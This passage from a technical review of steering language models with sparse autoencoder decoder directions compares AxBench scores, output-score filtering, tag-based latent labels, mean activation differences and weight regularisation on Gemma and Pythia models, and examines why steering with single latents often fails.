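If w contains every latent's mean difference between the two sets of texts, W_dec w equals the average reconstruction for one set minus the average reconstruction for the other. This approximates the difference between the average activation vectors, which is often used as a steering vector and needs no autoencoder. A combined direction therefore differs from this simpler vector mainly in which latents it leaves out and how it weights the rest.

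#### Decomposing existing steering vectors

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains a BatchTopK autoencoder on a collection of steering vectors, with far fewer latents than an autoencoder for ordinary activations. The decoder has no bias and the inputs are not centred, so each reconstructed steering vector is a sum of decoder columns with non-negative weights. A decoder bias would add the same vector to every reconstruction, including those of steering vectors with nothing in common.

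## How well steering with decoder directions works

The Golden Gate Bridge latent is a single hand-picked example. Measuring how well steering works in general requires testing many concepts and comparing the results with other methods, as *AxBench* does.

### The AxBench scores

The benchmark steers Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B towards 500 concepts at each layer it tests. The concepts are labels from Neuronpedia, a public website of short explanations of latents, written by language models, so each concept has a latent that should represent it. The steered model answers ten ordinary instructions per concept, five for choosing the steering strength and five for the final score.

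A judge from the GPT-4o family of models rates each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/fluency + 1/instruction)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a model can't score well by repeating the concept endlessly or by ignoring it and answering the question.

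Averaged over both models, prompting scored 0.894 and sparse autoencoder latents scored 0.165. A response scores 0 if any of its ratings is zero, and between 1 and 2 otherwise, so about 8–17% of the responses steered with latents avoided a zero rating, compared with 45–89% of the prompted responses.

The table gives the scores for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | How it steers | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
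|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction per concept from labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the model's weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| DiffMean | Adds the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
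| Sparse autoencoder | Uses the decoder column of the labelled latent | 0.191 | 0.140 |

ReFT-r1 also steers with a single direction, so the low score in the last row is not the best that one direction can do. Prompting has a separate advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions.

Taking the concepts from the latents' labels helps the autoencoder because every concept then has a latent. But it also makes the test depend on those labels being right. If a latent represents something slightly different from its label, steering can work perfectly and still score zero. *AxBench* acknowledges that label quality may limit the autoencoders' scores.

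### Latents that detect and latents that produce

A correct label may not be enough to predict the effect of steering with a latent, because labels describe the texts on which the latent fires. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular tokens.

They measure both roles with the logit lens, which passes a decoder column through the model's final normalisation and output matrix as if it were the last layer's activation vector. This scores every token in the vocabulary, and they keep the top 20. A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list.

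The output score requires an intervention. Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent by ten times the highest activation of any latent on the prompt. From the list of 20, they then take the token that the steered model ranks highest as the next token, and compute

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is this value minus the same value without steering. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a rank of 100 barely reduces the first factor. In practice, the output score is close to the probability that the steered model gives to the most likely of the 20 tokens.

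One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it did not make the model write about anything primary. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". Steering with a latent in layer 22, which has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0, made the model write fluently about a girl's messy hair.

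Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each layer of both Gemma models. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The last third showed the opposite pattern, and many latents in the layers between scored low on both. A few latents scored high on both, but they often produced words that commonly follow the concept. For example, one latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

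#### How much selection helps

In the first test of this selection method, Arad and colleagues counted how often tokens from a latent's list of 20 appeared in short steered texts. The average rose from about 0.5–0.6 for all latents to 1.1–1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Randomly chosen subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement. Selecting latents only by later layer gave an average of about 0.8, so the output score helps beyond the choice of layer. However, the selection and the test use the same 20 tokens, and a latent that makes one of them likely after a neutral prompt should also produce more of them in longer text.

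AxBench is a more independent test because its judge looks for the labelled concept. The table shows the scores on Gemma-2-9B after removing latents below each threshold.

| Lowest output score allowed | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues' strictest filter improved on their own unfiltered scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The two- to threefold gain they describe compares their filtered scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 in *AxBench*, which are much lower than their unfiltered scores. They suggest that their unfiltered scores may be higher because of a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge.

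At layer 31, the filtered latents did better than ReFT-r1 (0.401) but not LoRA or LoReFT. At layer 20, they reached 87% of ReFT-r1's score. The paper reports 90.7% of the best method's score, but that figure matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored lower than ReFT-r1. The filtered averages seem to cover only concepts whose latents passed the threshold, while the other methods' averages cover all the concepts. Researchers can use filtering to find the latents worth using, but it gives them no way to steer towards the concepts it removes.

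### Labels from tagged text

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels as well as the selection. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag each post with its topics, and looked for latents that fire on posts with a particular tag. Their method has four steps:

1. For each post, compute the share of tokens on which a latent fires.
2. Predict that the post has the tag if this share exceeds a cut-off, and choose the cut-off between 5% and 95% that gives the best match with the real tags.
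3. Discard tags that appear on too few posts (the minimum was about 50) and latents with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag in each forum.

The match score is a version of F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c · FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts that the latent correctly matches to the tag, FP the number it wrongly matches, and FN the number it misses. The factor c rescales the false positives as if every tag appeared on one post in a thousand, which makes the scores of common and rare tags comparable. For a tag on 1% of posts, c is about 10. The score therefore strongly favors latents that rarely fire much on posts without the tag.

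Jørgensen and Hansen tested the selected latents on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B with AxBench's ratings. For several forums, the average score was about the same as LoRA's in *AxBench*, which was 0.602 at layer 20 and 0.580 at layer 31. The comparison is approximate because they used layers 17 and 32. They had tuned the method on layer 32 and seven of the forums, but it also worked at layer 17. Prompting still scored higher overall, and its scores improved with the new labels, perhaps because one-word tags make clearer prompts.

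On the concept rating alone, steering scored nearly as well as prompting, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and instruction following. In one example, the model was asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a latent for China turned up, and it recommended the sights of Beijing. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept and 0 for following the instruction, so the overall score was 0. With an alcohol latent turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French but added a warning about drinking, and this answer scored 1.5.

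Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking what a latent represents than for running a product. Their test is easier than AxBench because they searched a dictionary of 131,000 latents for the best matches to any of a forum's tags, whereas AxBench starts from a fixed list of concepts.

Using labelled posts also weakens one of the main arguments for sparse autoencoders, that they find features without labels. The same posts could be used to train a direction for each tag directly. In *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a set of annotated song lyrics written in response to Jørgensen and Hansen, one of the AxBench researchers objects that this reintroduces supervision. The notes estimate that the computing time to retrain Google's Gemma Scope suite would cost $210,000 to $350,000, and argue that thousands of small supervised models would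 be cheaper. That cost matters less to people using Gemma Scope, which Google has already trained and published.

### Comparison with mean activation differences

Xie compared single decoder columns with the simplest supervised alternative, the mean activation difference, on the Gemma 2 models. Xie computed this difference from the same prompts with and without a request for a particular behaviour.

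To choose the columns, Xie encoded the last token of each prompt with and without the request, listed the most active latents in each case, and removed those in both lists. For mathematics, the request was eight examples with step-by-step solutions. The steered model then had to solve new problems without examples.

#### Repeated words and the decaying coefficient

On mathematics problems, constant steering made the model repeat the word "Since", probably because the decoder column for step-by-step reasoning makes "Since" a likely next word. That is useful at the start of an answer, but a constant coefficient has the same effect after every token, including "Since" itself. On Gemma-2-2B, accuracy collapsed at a constant coefficient of 600. A constant coefficient of 200 preserved some accuracy but was worse than a decaying one.

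Xie's decaying coefficient at generation step t, counting from zero, is

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

Here ω and k control how fast the steering fades, and k = 0 gives constant steering. After adding the column, Xie rescales the activation vector to its original length. With α = 400 and ω = 0.5, the coefficients are:

| Step t | k = 0 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 400 | 119 | 79 |
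| 2 | 400 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 400 | 15 | 5 |
| 8 | 400 | 3 | 0.6 |

Almost all of the steering therefore happens in the first few tokens.

#### Results on mathematics

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of school mathematics problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. An answer counts as correct if the right number appears anywhere in the response.

| Method | 2B, GSM8K | 2B, SVAMP | 9B, GSM8K | 9B, SVAMP |
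|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8 | 39.7 | 22.4 | 64.7 |
| Mean activation difference | 13.0 | 42.2 | 58.7 | 56.0 |
| One decoder column | 18.9 | 43.5 | 52.2 | 70.8 |
| One word added to the prompt | 18.4 | 44.2 | 51.6 | 68.3 |
| Eight worked examples | 27.3 | 48.5 | 69.7 | 80.6 |

With two further problem sets included, steering with the decoder column beat steering with the mean difference in seven of eight comparisons, all except GSM8K on the larger model. The larger model's scores use the better decay exponent for each problem set (3 for GSM8K and 4 for SVAMP), which may slightly inflate the decoder column's results.

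Adding one word to the prompt ("Since" for the smaller model, "to" for the larger) gave nearly the same accuracy as steering with a column, as the fourth row shows, which makes the steering result less impressive. The two were within one percentage point of each other in seven of the eight comparisons. A fast-decaying coefficient mainly changes the first few tokens, so it may do little more than choose how the answer begins. The mean difference similarly made the larger model's answers begin with "First", and adding that word to the prompt gave 58.2% on GSM8K.

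#### Results on instruction following

Xie also tested whether steering could replace an instruction about format. The test used the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and part of IFEval, a benchmark of instructions for which a program can check whether the model complied. Without steering or an instruction, the model never wrote in all lowercase or all uppercase.

| Required format | Mean difference | Best decoder column | Written instruction |
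|---|---|---|---|
| All lowercase | 95.6% | 92.2% | 80.0% |
| All uppercase | 65.5% | 81.6% | 70.1% |

When the task was to answer in JSON, steering with the mean difference succeeded 97.6% of the time and steering with the best column only 43.9%. Adding the word "JSON" to the prompt succeeded 67.1% of the time. The two kinds of steering were about equal at making the model answer in a particular language. Steering with columns failed when the task was to include a specific word, because nearly the same latents were active with and without the instruction, so there was no clear candidate to steer with.

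These tests used a constant coefficient. Constant steering may work better for a property that every token should have, such as lowercase letters, than for one that mainly affects how an answer begins.

### Weight regularisation

The studies above choose among the columns of existing autoencoders. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* instead changes how the autoencoder learns them. It adds a penalty on the squared weights to the training loss:

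λ_w (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

The decoder columns have length 1, so the decoder's part of the penalty is constant and only the encoder weights shrink. The experiment used TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, and k was 40 in the steering test.

The researchers sampled 300 live latents from an autoencoder trained with the penalty and 300 from one trained without it. Here, a latent is live if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1. A language model tried to explain each latent, and the researchers steered with each one that got a valid explanation, on three prompts at α = 5. GPT-5.1 then compared the steered and unsteered texts on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no difference in how they related to the explained concept and 4 or 5 counted as success.

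| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Live latents | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Sampled latents with a valid explanation | 300 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
| Successful steering | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 555 (13.0%) |
| Live latents recurring across three training runs | under 2% | about 35% |

The doubled success rate covers only latents with a valid explanation. If the other 115 latents had all failed, the rate with the penalty would have been 72 of 900, or 8.0%, which is too close to 6.3% to rule out chance. The researchers did not steer those latents, so the true figure could be higher. Even the better autoencoder failed in 87% of the tests, although a fixed α of 5 was probably too weak or too strong for some latents.

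Stability improved much more, and it did so at all four values of k that the researchers tested. A latent counted as recurring if it had a match in the other runs with cosine similarities above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions.

The penalty removed about 90% of the latents. The researchers think this is the main reason steering improved, because weak and redundant directions no longer interfered. At k = 40, the remaining columns overlapped about as much as those of the ordinary autoencoder, so reduced overlap does not explain the improvement. The researchers did not train an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,700 latents for comparison, but they suspect it would learn similar latents.

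### Separating the causes of failure

A steering test can fail because the label is wrong, the latent detects a concept without making the model write about it, its decoder column mixes several features, or the coefficient is too large for the text to stay fluent. The experiments distinguish some of these causes better than others.

Xie's format tests show that labels can be misleading. The two columns that made the model write in lowercase had labels about audio production and punctuation, and the one that made it write in uppercase had a label about rules in user agreements. All three would probably have failed in AxBench, because its judge would have looked for the concepts in the labels.

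Jørgensen and Hansen tested the choice of latent separately from the new labels by comparing their selected latents with random ones, using the original Neuronpedia labels for both groups. The selected latents still steered better, so the choice of latent matters even without new labels. However, their original labels may also have been more accurate, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of latent choice from that of label accuracy.

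The judge can also score a successful intervention as a failure. Steered with a latent labelled "cavalry", the model explained that "The horse is ready to eat" means the animal is hungry, and the judge gave the response 0 for the concept. It also gave 0 when a latent labelled "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish. In a small trial, students rated some responses more generously than the judge did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence that the judge favoured particular steering methods.

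The clearest case of a latent that detects a concept but doesn't produce it is the "primary" latent, which had an accurate label but failed at every steering strength. It is less clear how common this problem is among latents that researchers would choose. Filtering by output score helped Arad and colleagues considerably at layer 20, but removing the same filter from Jørgensen and Hansen's method made only a modest difference. Their matching with the tags may already have excluded most of the latents that the filter would remove.

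None of these experiments isolates the effect of columns that mix features. ReFT-r1's higher score shows that better directions exist for many concepts, but a wrong label could equally explain the column's lower score. There is some evidence for the opposite problem, where a concept is split over several columns. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* found that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores does not give the best steering. Latents whose columns point in a similar direction to a classifier for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, so adding the split-off latents to the selection may help.

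The effect of the coefficient is easier to isolate, because researchers can change it while keeping the decoder column fixed. The latent that produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair at a moderate coefficient produced only "hair hair hair" at a higher one. AxBench chose the coefficient separately for each concept and the autoencoders still scored poorly, so tuning it does not solve every problem.

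#### Activation function and sparsity

AxBench used Gemma Scope autoencoders with a relatively high L0, because those were the ones with labels on Neuronpedia. Jørgensen and Hansen mainly used the sparsest versions, with an L0 of about 10, but found that less sparse ones steered about as well. A high L0 is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores in AxBench. They report that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* found that more interpretable latents tend to steer better, most clearly in JumpReLU autoencoders with a low L0. That result is about how well interpretability predicts steering, so it doesn't contradict theirs.

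There is less evidence about how the activation function affects steering. AxBench and the replies to it rely mostly on Gemma Scope, whose autoencoders all use JumpReLU, and the weight-regularisation study tested steering only with TopK. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with Llama Scope, a TopK suite, but the activation function may not be the reason, because the language model and the training also differed. Zhu and colleagues made a more direct comparison in a refusal test on Qwen3-4B, where the gain was more than 60 points and the choice between AbsTopK and TopK changed it by only about 3.
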